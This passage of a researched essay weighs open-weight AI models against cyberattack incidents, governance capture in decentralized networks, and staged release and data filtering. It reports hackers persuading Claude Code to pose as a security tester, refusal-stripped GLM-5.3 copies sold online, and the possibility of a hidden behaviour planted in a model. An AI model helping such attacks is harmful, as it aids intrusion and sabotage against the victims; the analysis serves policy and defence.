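A closed model might also have worked if its developer had approved Hugging Face beforehand. SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. Such programmes let approved defenders do work that the safeguards would otherwise block. They reduce the need for open weights, but only for organisations that join before an attack, and users still have to send sensitive logs to another company. The training organisation SANS advises security teams to test an open-weight model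 in advance as their fallback, rather than rely on an exception process.

### Hacking without being watched

Saxe also argues that open weights help attackers. A criminal who uses a closed model has to keep opening fake accounts and tricking the model into helping. The developer keeps records, so if it later discovers the misuse, it can learn the criminal's methods, goals and targets. In Saxe's view, this risk had held criminals back from using AI agents until GLM-5.2 appeared in June 2026. A gang could run that model privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips in a warehouse.

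He predicted that an underground market would emerge to sell access to such models, as one already does for stolen passwords. According to Blanco, Anthropic found that developers had published versions of GLM-5.3 without its refusals within days of its release. Part of the predicted market now operates openly, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) links to two companies that sell online access to models modified in this way. Their customers don't need their own chips, but they must trust the host not to keep records or cooperate with the police.

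Saxe nevertheless opposes restrictions on both open and closed models. He argues that attackers already have open models and won't rely heavily on closed ones, so restricting closed models mainly hurts defenders. He wants developers to make their best closed models widely available while they watch for abuse and respond quickly. Defenders would then have better tools than attackers.

This part of his argument is persuasive, but it supports wider access to closed models, which doesn't require anyone to publish weights. He argues for open release on different grounds. He accepts that stronger American open models would help some attackers work unseen, but he worries more that organisations in democratic countries will come to depend on Chinese open models. Many would let those models run commands on their servers, and he fears the Chinese government could influence what the models do. He also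 thinks the United States and China would never cooperate closely enough to stop the technology from spreading.

Hugging Face's experience partly supports him, since the company turned to a Chinese model in an emergency. But his argument is about who supplies open models, and it doesn't show that these models help defenders more than attackers. Someone who thinks they mostly help attackers could address his worry by keeping Chinese models away from important servers.

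### Which models attackers have used

| Incident | Model behind the attack |
|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, September 2025 | Closed: Anthropic's Claude Code |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Closed: OpenAI models during a test |
| Jadepuffer ransomware, July 2026 | Unclear |
| Theft of data from Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Open-source agents, but the model is unclear |
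| Increase in attacks by Chinese hackers, reported in August 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek, an open-weight model |
| PHP2Shell, October 2026 | Researchers found the flaws with closed models; attackers' models are unclear |

In the 2025 espionage campaign, hackers told Claude Code to act as a cybersecurity employee testing systems. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored them and estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work without direct human control. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic* quotes an independent analyst, Michal Wozniak, who dismissed the episode as advanced automation. Either way, the campaign shows that a closed model's trained refusals can fail and that monitoring doesn't deter every attacker.

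The clearest sign that attackers have used openly available AI against a government comes from Taiwan. The Israeli security company Dream reported in August 2026 that a team of AI agents had stolen credentials and other data from an unnamed Asian government. Al-Monitor's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that Taiwan confirmed the next day that it had been attacked, without naming a culprit. Axios described the agents as open-source, but that could refer to the software that directs a model rather than the model itself. This ambiguity weakens the case as evidence about open weights.

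Chinese hackers more than doubled the volume of their attacks by using DeepSeek, according to the OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a news report. The hackers also used Claude Code and ChatGPT. People can download DeepSeek's models or use them through the company's own service. If these hackers used the service, the increase did not come from downloaded copies.

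Forlini writes that in July the security company Sysdig reported what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, carried out by an agent it named Jadepuffer. A later version targeted companies' own AI models, which are expensive to train and may have no backup.

So many serious software flaws became public in October 2026 that people called it "Black October". The most alarming were two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language behind most websites. They could let an attacker run commands on a web server, and the security expert Schneier (2026) warned that updating PHP was the only remedy. The Next Web reported that researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI's and Google's models. News of them leaked early, and organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell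 postmortem* (December 2026). By October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass attacks.

PHP2Shell therefore began as a success for defenders with closed models. Open models may have mattered afterwards, when attackers were racing to exploit the flaws before websites installed the fix, but there is no public evidence of how much.

In *Cybersecurity Monday*, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) compare the situation to the first weeks of COVID-19, when few people saw what was coming. Their list of recent incidents includes a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and a breach at the password manager 1Password. But the list is a poor measure of the effects of AI, and an even poorer one of open models, because it also includes a halt to American flights caused by a router upgrade.

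### Why the record is incomplete

Attackers used closed models in most of the attacks where the model is publicly known, according to Nathan Lambert's analysis, which Blanco summarises. That could mean attackers prefer closed models, or that attacks using them leave more evidence. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in detail because the hackers' requests went through its servers. When a gang runs its own copy of a model, investigators usually see only the damage, unless they seize the gang's computers or the gang leaves traces.

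Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with private copies of open ones. Developers notice and report 40 of the attacks with closed models, while investigators identify the model in only five of the attacks with open ones. The public record would then contain eight times as many attacks with closed models, even though the true numbers were equal.

Successful defence is just as hard to count. If a hospital repairs a flaw before anyone exploits it, there is no incident to report. Hugging Face published how it had used GLM-5.2, but many companies would rather not discuss a break-in. Counting the known cases therefore can't show which side has gained more.

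Changes in the number of attacks over time offer some evidence. If private copies of open models help attackers a lot, attacks should increase after the release of a much better open model, especially attacks by groups that had shown little skill before. But researchers would struggle to isolate this effect, because closed models were improving in the same months and news of AI-assisted hacking may have encouraged more criminals to try it.

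### Lambert's second thoughts

Lambert has long defended open models, but in 2026 he publicly reconsidered how dangerous they are for cybersecurity. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he criticised what he saw as fearmongering about open weights, but he conceded in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that an open model as good at hacking as Mythos was a harder case than earlier worries, because the danger to computer systems was already real.

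On October 6, in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, he wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached roughly the ability that made people fear Mythos, yet little seemed to have changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He thought the release would have led to more attacks by speeding up existing trends rather than causing a sudden break. Critics of open weights had in effect predicted unprecedented harm, and he thought they would be proven wrong.

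After Black October began, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published October 30, that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that he was not a cybersecurity expert. He now thought "fine" was probably the wrong word for a period when companies would have to change how they build and maintain software, at great expense. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted instability but not collapse. He still objected to stronger warnings, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's remark in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos.

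Lambert's main reason for optimism is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a real attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page. Lambert also took reports of overworked emergency security teams as a sign that the system was responding.

His argument about April has a weakness. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview for months to find flaws in critical software. If everyone had received the weights in April, attackers could have searched for those flaws at the same time. A calm September may therefore show that the delay worked, which would support the critics' case for holding back powerful models.

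Still, GLM-5.3's release has not led to the immediate collapse that the most alarming warnings suggested. This is evidence against the idea that one open model with Mythos's hacking skill would be enough to cripple the internet. It is much weaker evidence against a slower rise in theft and extortion, which could be large but hard to trace to any model.

### Why biology is different

A software company can attack its own product with AI before release, fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of machines within hours, and restore a damaged system from a backup. Nobody can do the equivalent for human bodies, which *Some thoughts on open-source AI* calls "a roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface". The essay begins with a strong presumption in favour of openness, but its author worries about AI making it possible to kill billions of people, and worries less about terrorists gaining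 that ability than about states such as North Korea.

The capability gap also gives defenders less protection in biology than in software. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* suggests that a lead of about six months would give society time to prepare for dangerous open-weight AI acting on its own, but treats deliberate misuse by people as more troubling. Developers can fix a lot of software in six months, but the first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to win approval, which was exceptionally fast, and much longer to reach most of the world.

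Attackers face more obstacles in biology too, since they need more than a computer. Governments can make some laboratory materials harder to get, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to screen orders and customers. These measures would work whether the attacker's model was open or closed.

Lambert hopes that experience with GLM-5.3 will provide answers after years of argument about open weights. Learning from experience is reasonable in cybersecurity, where most attacks do limited damage and each one helps defenders prepare for the next. It is riskier with engineered pandemics, because the first clear evidence that a model had made a difference could come from a catastrophe.

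## How the governance of a decentralized network can be captured

When Z.ai's staff saw how good GLM-5.3 was at hacking, the company could decide on its own to hold the weights back for two weeks. If a decentralized network had trained the model, its members would have had to agree on the delay, and anyone who wanted the weights sooner could have tried to take over the vote.

The people who govern a core decide what it is trained on, which safeguards ship with it, who gets paid and who may join. A government might seek control of these decisions to put its own version of history in the training data. A criminal group might want to vote down a filter, and a company with many chips might want the network to pay more for computing and admit fewer competitors. Application companies would then pass the results on to their customers. A single lost vote becomes capture if the winners use it to award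 themselves more tokens or rewrite the voting rules so that they stay in control.

Allen and colleagues found in August 2026 that the mainstream AI community had yet to adopt decentralized governance in any real way, so there is little direct evidence from AI. Most of the evidence comes from networks that lend or trade cryptocurrency, which researchers call decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs. Their members vote with governance tokens, and most attackers have wanted the money in the shared treasury. Someone who captured an AI core might want influence instead, which would be harder to notice than a theft.

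### How many tokens an attacker needs

In most of these networks one token gives one vote, and anyone can buy tokens. An attacker with more than half of them always wins a simple majority vote. Since most holders don't vote, a much smaller share is usually enough.

Let a be the attacker's share of all tokens. Other people hold the remaining 1 − a. Suppose a share t of their tokens votes, all against the attacker. The attacker wins if:

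a > t × (1 − a), which is the same as a > t / (1 + t)

| Share of other holders' tokens that votes against | Attacker needs more than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 50% |

Actual turnout falls near the top of this table. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on such networks, found that on average only 5 percent of all tokens voted across 26 networks. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 4.3 percent in a later sample.

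The formula assumes that everyone else who votes is opposed, so an attacker with some honest supporters needs even less. But an obvious attack can bring out people who rarely vote, and attackers have found ways to prevent that. Feichtinger and colleagues describe an attacker who submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals to Synthetify, a trading network, over two months in 2023. Nobody else voted on any of them, so the attacker knew that no one was watching and passed a proposal with hidden code that emptied the treasury. In May 2023 another attacker copied an earlier, legitimate proposal to Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. Members approved the copy, and the attacker then replaced its code with a program that withdrew the network's tokens.

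An AI network would be especially vulnerable to disguised proposals because voters can't check a new set of weights, or ten million new training documents, by reading them, whereas a careful programmer can find a malicious line in a payment program.

The attack also has to be worth its price. If all of a network's tokens were worth $1 billion, 9.1 percent would cost about $91 million, or more if the buying drove up the price. The attacker could sell the tokens afterwards, probably at a loss. Feichtinger and colleagues found that in March 2024 the treasury of one network, Ampleforth, held outside assets worth about five times as much as all the tokens that could then be used to vote. Capturing an AI core would also bring influence over every product built on it, which a state might consider well worth $91 million.

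### Borrowed and bought votes

An attacker needs to own tokens only briefly. In a flash loan, a borrower takes out and repays money within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including the loan, so the lender can lend very large sums to a stranger without collateral.

Beanstalk, a network that issued a currency meant to stay worth one dollar, lost its funds on April 17, 2022, to an attacker who used a loan to gain control of its voting. Its emergency rule let a two-thirds vote carry out a proposal immediately once the proposal was at least 24 hours old. The attacker submitted a proposal that looked like a donation to Ukraine but contained hidden code, according to *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023). After the waiting period, the attacker took a flash loan of about $1 billion and used it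 to get roughly 80 percent of the voting power, according to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025). In one transaction, the attacker approved the proposal, took the money and repaid the loan. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million.

Researchers warned Maker, a lending network, in February 2020 that flash loans made it easier to seize its governance, and Maker changed its system in response, according to *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020).

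Ordinary loans create a similar weakness. According to FXStreet (2021), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin pointed out that a token borrower has "governance power without economic interest", while the lender has the reverse. The borrower can vote for something that ruins the network, then return the tokens without losing anything when their price falls.

An attacker can also pay holders for their votes, which may cost far less than the holders stand to lose. Suppose 10,000 people each hold tokens worth $100, and a harmful proposal would halve their value, for a total loss of $500,000. If each person thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that their own vote will decide the result, they would expect to lose only 5 cents by selling it. An attacker who offers $1 a vote could therefore buy a majority for $5,001. Once the proposal passed, each seller would have lost $50 in token value and gained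 $1, leaving them $49 poorer.

Services for renting votes already exist. Paladin Lending lets holders deposit tokens and earn a fee when someone else votes with them, though a survey by Feichtinger and colleagues found that it held too few tokens for an attack on its own. Researchers have also built prototypes of "dark DAOs", which would buy votes in secret so other members couldn't tell an attack was under way. Nobody had found one in use when the survey appeared.

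### Compound's proposal 289

Compound, another lending network, nearly lost $24 million in July 2024 to people who bought and borrowed votes on the open market. A group called the Golden Boys, led by a trader known as Humpy, proposed moving 499,000 of the network's COMP tokens into an investment product the group would run. Members had rejected two earlier versions of the proposal.

*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) traces how the attackers gathered votes in Compound for their third proposal. Over four months, 29 wallets received about 564,000 tokens through four exchanges, and the attackers borrowed another 118,000 through Compound. Other members suspected that they held about 325,000, less than half the true number, and many probably expected the third proposal to fail like the first two. More than four-fifths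 of the votes in favour were cast in the last 34 minutes.

The proposal passed on July 28 by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024). There are ten million COMP tokens, so 6.8 percent of them were used to vote for the proposal and 6.3 percent against it. The formula gives a threshold of about 6.4 percent for that much opposition.

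Humpy denied that this was theft and said the terms of the investment prevented anyone from diverting the money. Wintermute, a trading firm that votes in Compound, replied that only the Golden Boys could withdraw it. Unchained reported that the Golden Boys soon agreed to cancel the proposal in return for a new product that would pay holders of COMP. By some estimates, the 499,000 tokens would have let Humpy influence later votes, so one narrow win could have led to lasting control.

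### Who holds the votes

Delegation is the usual remedy for low turnout. A holder who doesn't want to study every proposal can assign votes to a delegate who does, and still keep the tokens. This brings more votes into each decision, but it puts them in few hands. Madhwal and colleagues examined 54 networks and had data on delegates for 52. In the median network:

- the largest delegate held 42 percent of all delegated votes
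- the two largest together held a majority
- the ten largest held 98 percent

Most networks set a quorum, the minimum number of votes that makes a decision valid. In 24 of the 38 networks where the researchers could calculate this, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone. That delegate might still lose the vote, and the figures aren't evidence that delegates work together. But an attacker would have to bribe or threaten only a few people. Delegates may also be cheaper to bribe than token owners, because they don't lose money when the tokens fall in value. Most are publicly known, though, and would risk their reputations and possibly prosecution.

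A high quorum can cause the opposite problem. In 11 of the 54 networks, the quorum was larger than all the delegated votes combined, so members couldn't pass anything. Someone still has to run such a network, and power then goes to whoever can act without a vote.

Rules meant to protect a network can also concentrate its votes. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 large networks on Ethereum. Thirty-six required token holders to register before voting, and in 32 of those, fewer than half of the eligible tokens were registered. Fifteen required voters to lock up their tokens for a time, which keeps out short-term attackers but also people who may need the money. Five let people vote with tokens they hadn't fully earned yet, such as those promised to staff.

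Cryptocurrency exchanges also concentrate voting power because they store tokens for millions of customers. According to *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), they hold large amounts of governance tokens and could technically vote with them, but had not done so. On Steem, however, exchanges did vote with tokens they held.

### Steem and the exchanges

Steem was a blockchain for blogs and social media. Its token holders elected 20 main "witnesses", who ran the servers and decided which software changes to adopt. In February 2020 Justin Sun, founder of the rival blockchain Tron, bought Steemit, the company that had started the network. He also got the company's 65 million tokens, which carried about 20 percent of the vote, according to Modern Consensus' *Huobi, Binance Steemed at Justin Sun Hive Takeover*.

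Community members said that Steemit had always promised to use those tokens to develop the network. On February 24 the witnesses adopted a software change that stopped Sun from voting with the tokens. On March 2 he got around the change with help from the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex. The Block's *Tron takeover?* reports that the exchanges committed more than 42 million tokens to the vote, many of which belonged to their customers. Sun's side replaced all 20 witnesses and restored his voting rights. Under the network's rules, the customers' tokens would have been locked for 13 weeks, so the new managers planned an emergency change to free them sooner.

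Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said he had thought it was a routine upgrade and that Binance "didn't take a penny". Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes after the protests, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020).

Sun's side called the freeze on his tokens illegal. His complaint was reasonable, since 20 witnesses had taken away the voting rights of tokens he had just bought. Each side thought the other was capturing the network. The customers whose tokens settled the matter had no say in either decision. An AI network could have the same problem if cloud companies or popular apps held tokens for their users.

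### Bittensor's validators and founders

Bittensor, the network whose tokens paid for Covenant-72B, is the most useful example for AI. It consists of separate markets, called "subnets", that each reward one kind of work, such as training a model or answering questions. Miners do the work and validators score it. A validator's influence depends on its stake, the tokens it and its supporters have committed.

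The network takes the median of the validators' scores, weighted by stake. Suppose validators with 60 percent of a subnet's stake give a miner 0.2 and the others give 0.9. The median is 0.2, so the network cuts the higher scores down to that level. Validators also earn less when they disagree with the result. This works well against a dishonest minority, but if dishonest validators hold most of the stake, the honest ones earn less.

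Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, studied records of all 64 active subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, under 1 percent of wallets could together have formed a majority by stake. Rewards also followed wealth more closely than quality. The correlation between stake and reward among validators was about 0.80 to 0.95, while the correlation between miners' rewards and their scores for trustworthy work was only 0.10 to 0.30.

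The researchers work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI project. The number of wallets isn't the number of people in control, because one person can own many wallets and a validator's stake can come from many supporters. The records also end just before February 2025, when there was a major change in how new tokens are divided among the subnets. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided the division and so, in effect, what kinds of AI work to pay for. Since then, it has depended on how much people invest in each subnet.

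A dispute in 2026 showed that a founder could still have a lot of influence under the new rules. Covenant AI, the team behind Covenant-72B, left Bittensor on April 9 and called its governance "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of cutting off payments to the team's subnets, removing its power to moderate its own discussion channels, withdrawing support for its infrastructure, and selling tokens to pressure the team.

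Steeves denied abusing his position, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had no power to suspend payments and no privileges beyond those of any other holder. By his account, he temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts because Dare was removing honest criticism. He also said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because the subnets weren't running, and that the sales were less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He didn't respond to the claim that he effectively controls the three-person group that must sign network upgrades.

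The public evidence doesn't show who was right, but both men agree that Steeves sold tokens in Covenant's subnets, and Steeves acknowledged that such sales affect a subnet's payments. A large investor can therefore reduce a team's income without winning a vote or breaking a rule. Bittensor's main token also fell by about 15 percent within two hours of the announcement, which reduced the value of everyone else's pay.

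### Capture without votes

A core could give every member an equal vote and still depend on one of them. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) proposes an AI commons where contributing more money or chips doesn't bring more votes. Garrido Merchán argues that this prevents anyone from buying formal control, but concedes that a dominant supplier can still threaten to leave. If one company provides 60 of a network's 100 servers, the other members can refuse its demands only if they can replace those servers. He doubts that a network could currently replace its chip manufacturer. Marin similarly depends on Jensen Huang's foundation. There is no sign that the foundation has tried to influence the project, but Marin would have struggled to continue without its gift.

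Whoever runs the main website can also control what voters see. Pahari and colleagues report that anyone may submit a proposal to Maker, but its voting site shows only those that a core team puts forward. Tally, a voting website that many networks use, had a bug for almost four months in 2021 that recorded some votes against a proposal as votes in favour. Feichtinger and colleagues found no evidence that the bug changed a result, but a malicious operator could have done the same deliberately. In an AI network, the operator of the main download site could replace the model members approved with an altered one.

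Half of the 48 networks that Pahari and colleagues studied hold their votes outside the blockchain, where voting is free. A small group with special keys must then carry out the results, and it can ignore a vote it dislikes. An AI network would probably need a similar group, since someone has to start the training run and publish the weights.

An attacker can become a maintainer of a software project by making useful contributions. XZ Utils is a free compression program included in most versions of Linux, and for years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. In 2022 other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that the project was moving too slowly and urged Collin to share control. He had said that his mental health was limiting his work. Jia Tan gradually became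 a trusted maintainer and, in February 2024, published a version with a hidden backdoor. The backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers through their remote-login program.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor by chance while investigating why logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than usual. He published a warning on March 29, 2024. By then the compromised version had reached mainly test releases of Linux, so the damage was small.

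Open code helped Freund trace the problem, but it didn't prevent more than two years of deception. Part of the attack was disguised as test data, and a piece that activated it appeared only in the packaged download, not in the public source code that people were most likely to read. A maintainer of an AI core could similarly plant a hidden behaviour, but the altered model would run at its normal speed, so there would be no slowdown like the one that alerted Freund.

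A government can pressure the few people who hold a network's keys, even if it can't reach all the operators. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, and Dutch police arrested one of its developers the same week. Nobody could switch off the software, but the arrest was a warning to anyone who maintained similar tools. A government could also make its demands in secret. A key holder who received a private order like the one Anthropic got in June 2026 might comply without telling the other members.

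### Delays and vetoes

A network can impose three kinds of waiting period. A wait between getting tokens and voting stops people from using flash loans to vote. A wait between a proposal and the vote gives opponents time to organise, and a wait between approval and execution gives people time to cancel the decision or take their money out. Pahari and colleagues found that nine of the networks with voting on the blockchain had no wait before execution, while the rest had a wait of one to three days.

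A delay helps only if somebody notices the problem and has the power to stop it, as Madhwal and colleagues point out. Beanstalk's proposal was public for a day before the attack. A few days would also be too short to find a hidden behaviour in a new model. Delays also hold up good decisions. If researchers discovered that a core model could help someone build a pathogen, a three-day wait before withdrawing it would allow thousands more downloads.

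Some networks guard against last-minute votes like those at Compound. On the final day of voting, Lido accepts only votes against a proposal, and three other networks extend the deadline if a proposal reaches its quorum late. The remaining 44 networks in the study had no such protection.

Many networks let a trusted person or committee veto proposals, and this has worked fairly well. Pahari and colleagues studied ten attacks by people who had acquired large numbers of tokens. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted party could block the proposal. Compound appointed someone with a veto after proposal 289, and Beanstalk handed control to a small group of key holders. But a veto doesn't help if its holder isn't paying attention, as happened at Yuan Finance. The holder can also block honest proposals, so an attacker who captures the committee can veto any attempt by the members to remove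 it.

Without a veto, members may have to improvise. In November 2023 an attacker was about to win control of the remaining funds of Indexed Finance, an investment network. Members had already proposed locking the money away forever, and their proposal would have taken effect first. The attacker gave up in exchange for about $10,000.

### Counting people instead of tokens

Quadratic voting reduces the advantage of wealth by making a holder's votes equal to the square root of their tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes, and someone with 100 tokens gets 10. But if the rich holder splits the 10,000 tokens among 100 wallets, each wallet gets 10 votes, for a total of 1,000. With 10,000 wallets, the holder is back to 10,000 votes. Lui and Sun's proposal to cap the stake that counts in each Bittensor wallet has the same weakness, because both rules depend on knowing which wallets belong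 to the same person.

Identity checks could provide that knowledge and even allow one vote per person. Optimism, a network that extends Ethereum, has one chamber where token holders vote and another where approved citizens do. An attacker who bought tokens could capture only the first. But whoever approves the citizens controls who can vote in the second, and citizens can still sell their votes. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) argues that any system in which voters create their own keys on their own machines is open to vote buying and coercion, whatever identity checks it adds. Checks also keep out people who need to stay anonymous, such as the dissidents whom supporters of open models want to protect. The network SuperRare checks the identities of candidates for its group of key holders so that it can take them to court if they misbehave, but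 this also makes them easier for a government to find.

A network can assign votes by reputation instead of selling them. DXdao, for example, used voting tokens that members couldn't transfer, and its largest voter had only about 5 percent of the voting power. Assigning votes this way stops someone from buying control overnight, but it favours early members, and a patient attacker can earn a reputation, as Jia Tan did. Members can also secretly sell the keys to their accounts.

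### Rules that a vote cannot easily change

Constitutional rules limit what a group can do once it has captured a network's governance. A network might forbid any proposal to spend more than 1 percent of the treasury, which would have ruled out the transfer at Compound. An AI core might forbid releasing any model that fails certain safety tests, or require a two-thirds vote to change its safeguards.

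Requiring a two-thirds vote makes harmful changes harder to pass, but it also makes helpful ones easier to block. If the holders of 10 percent of the remaining tokens vote, all against the attacker, the attacker needs 16.7 percent of all tokens to push through a change, up from 9.1 percent under a simple majority. Blocking an urgent new safeguard takes just over a third of the votes cast, or only about 4.8 percent of all tokens. The network could instead require two-thirds to remove a safeguard and a simple majority to add one, but someone would have to decide which kind of change each proposal was. That could be hard, because a new filter might block instructions for making weapons and also censor a minority's language.

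Written limits therefore need an institution to interpret and enforce them. The writer Alex Chalmers, quoted by Belshaw in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, criticises plans for community control of AI that lack "mechanisms against capture" because they rely on capture disappearing along with today's companies. He wants power to be answerable to several authorities, including professional bodies, universities and open-source communities, with states guarding against a few larger dangers, for example by securing the most powerful models' weights. An attacker would then have to capture several institutions that choose their leaders in different ways. However, decisions would be slower, and the network would be less independent of the existing powers that many of its supporters wanted to escape.

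### The right to leave with a copy

Steem's members could resist Sun's takeover without winning the vote by leaving for a copy of the network, and some did, though Sun kept Steem. On March 17, 2020, leading developers announced a fork called Hive, which would copy the network and its users' balances but leave out Sun's 65 million tokens. It was due to start three days later with the support of Binance and Huobi, whose votes had helped Sun take over, according to Cryptonewz's *Steem Hard Forks Today Over Fears of Justin Sun Power Grab* (2020).

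The threat of a fork can also deter an attack, since tokens in an abandoned network are worth little. Buterin has cited Hive as a model and urged communities to prepare for a fork in advance. The Defiant reports that he would also destroy the tokens of anyone who had supported the attack, though only in the new copy. Some networks include a right to leave in their rules. When a large group of members left NounsDAO, which manages a shared fund, they took their proportional share of the money.

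If some members leave a captured network, the model's weights are easier to share than its money, because both sides can have a complete copy. Companies building on the core might stay with the captured version because it is better known. But the members who leave can keep using the last version they trusted, even if they can't afford to train a successor. Companies could likewise keep using earlier versions of software when their suppliers changed licences.

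A network can't easily limit the right to fork to people with good reasons for leaving. One group may fork because whoever captured the network removed its safeguards, and another because an honest majority added some, but both can take the same weights. Hive's developers left one man's tokens out of their fork, and the developers of an AI fork could just as freely leave out the safeguards that make the model refuse requests. Safeguards that members adopt by vote therefore bind only those who stay.

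Goertzel's network avoids this by never giving anyone a full copy, but if a captor took over, members who left would have to leave the most valuable part behind. A compromise would be to let only large groups take the model with them. Suppose 100 operators each held a secret share of the weights, and any 30 could rebuild the model. Thirty dissenters could then leave a captured network with a working core, but 30 people who wanted the model without its safeguards could also take it, as could one attacker who had broken into 30 machines. Raising the number to 60 would make theft harder, but a captor who controlled 41 operators could then stop the other 59 from leaving with the model.

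## Partial openness and other ways to spread control

A developer can delay publishing a model's weights, or publish a model trained without the most dangerous material. It can also keep the weights closed and let more people own, supervise or use the model. Each option gives up something that supporters of an open core want, and few have been tested much in practice.

### Releasing a model in stages

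In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access as it learns what people do with it. It can change its mind until it publishes the weights. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November. At the end it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But a developer can't delay other people's models, and two outside researchers published their own copy of the largest version in August, before OpenAI released it.

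Z.ai waited much less time with GLM-5.3, which it announced on August 14, 2026 and published on August 28. Baptista and Chen reported that it planned to use the time between to finish its safety assessments and give selected partners early access. It promised to audit some free software projects and to reserve the model's most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told the reporters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

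So the delay set a precedent, but there is little sign that it made the published model safer. Z.ai could verify only the people who used its own service, and within days of the release other developers had published versions without the refusals. Defenders may have gained more from the head start. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reports that the 2,400 flaws Z.ai says it found were in 269 software projects, about nine per project. Maintainers could fix some of those in two weeks, but many users take longer to install a fix. No public figures show how many flaws remained on August 28.

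Z.ai had also announced roughly when the wait would end. A staged release protects people only if bad results at one stage can stop the next, which is why CFG's *can open weight models ever be safe* argues for standards with clear thresholds for open release. For example, a developer could promise to keep the weights closed if the model can break into a well-defended network in a simulation.

Such a test has to cover what the model could do after someone alters it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to fine-tune it for harm before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would require this for every open release.

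Casper and colleagues also describe ways to hand over most of a model while keeping some control. In a split deployment, the hospital software firm would run most of the model on its own servers, and the developer would keep the remaining layers on its servers, so it could still cut off a user. But the two sides have to exchange data for every token the model writes. If each exchange took a twentieth of a second, a discharge letter of 1,000 tokens would take 50 seconds longer. Attackers have also reconstructed the hidden part of small models, and nobody knows how much harder this is with large ones.

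A developer could instead encrypt the whole model so that it runs only on inputs the developer has prepared. Existing tools can do this for models with tens of millions of weights, but GLM-5.3 is thousands of times larger. A third method makes a model run only on special secure chips, which small developers may not be able to afford. All three methods are meant as steps towards a full release, and each removes the independence that makes a private copy valuable.

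### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Data filtering is the safeguard that best survives a download, and it still lets people copy a model freely and use it privately. In the most thorough public experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2026, first published in 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon.

Their filter had two stages. A program searched every document for about 6,000 specialised terms and passed about nine in ten documents without further checks. A small language model then classified each document containing two or more of the terms by whether it was about the dangerous subject. An article on hospital hygiene might reach the second stage and be kept, while a paper on making a virus more infectious would be removed. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used in training.

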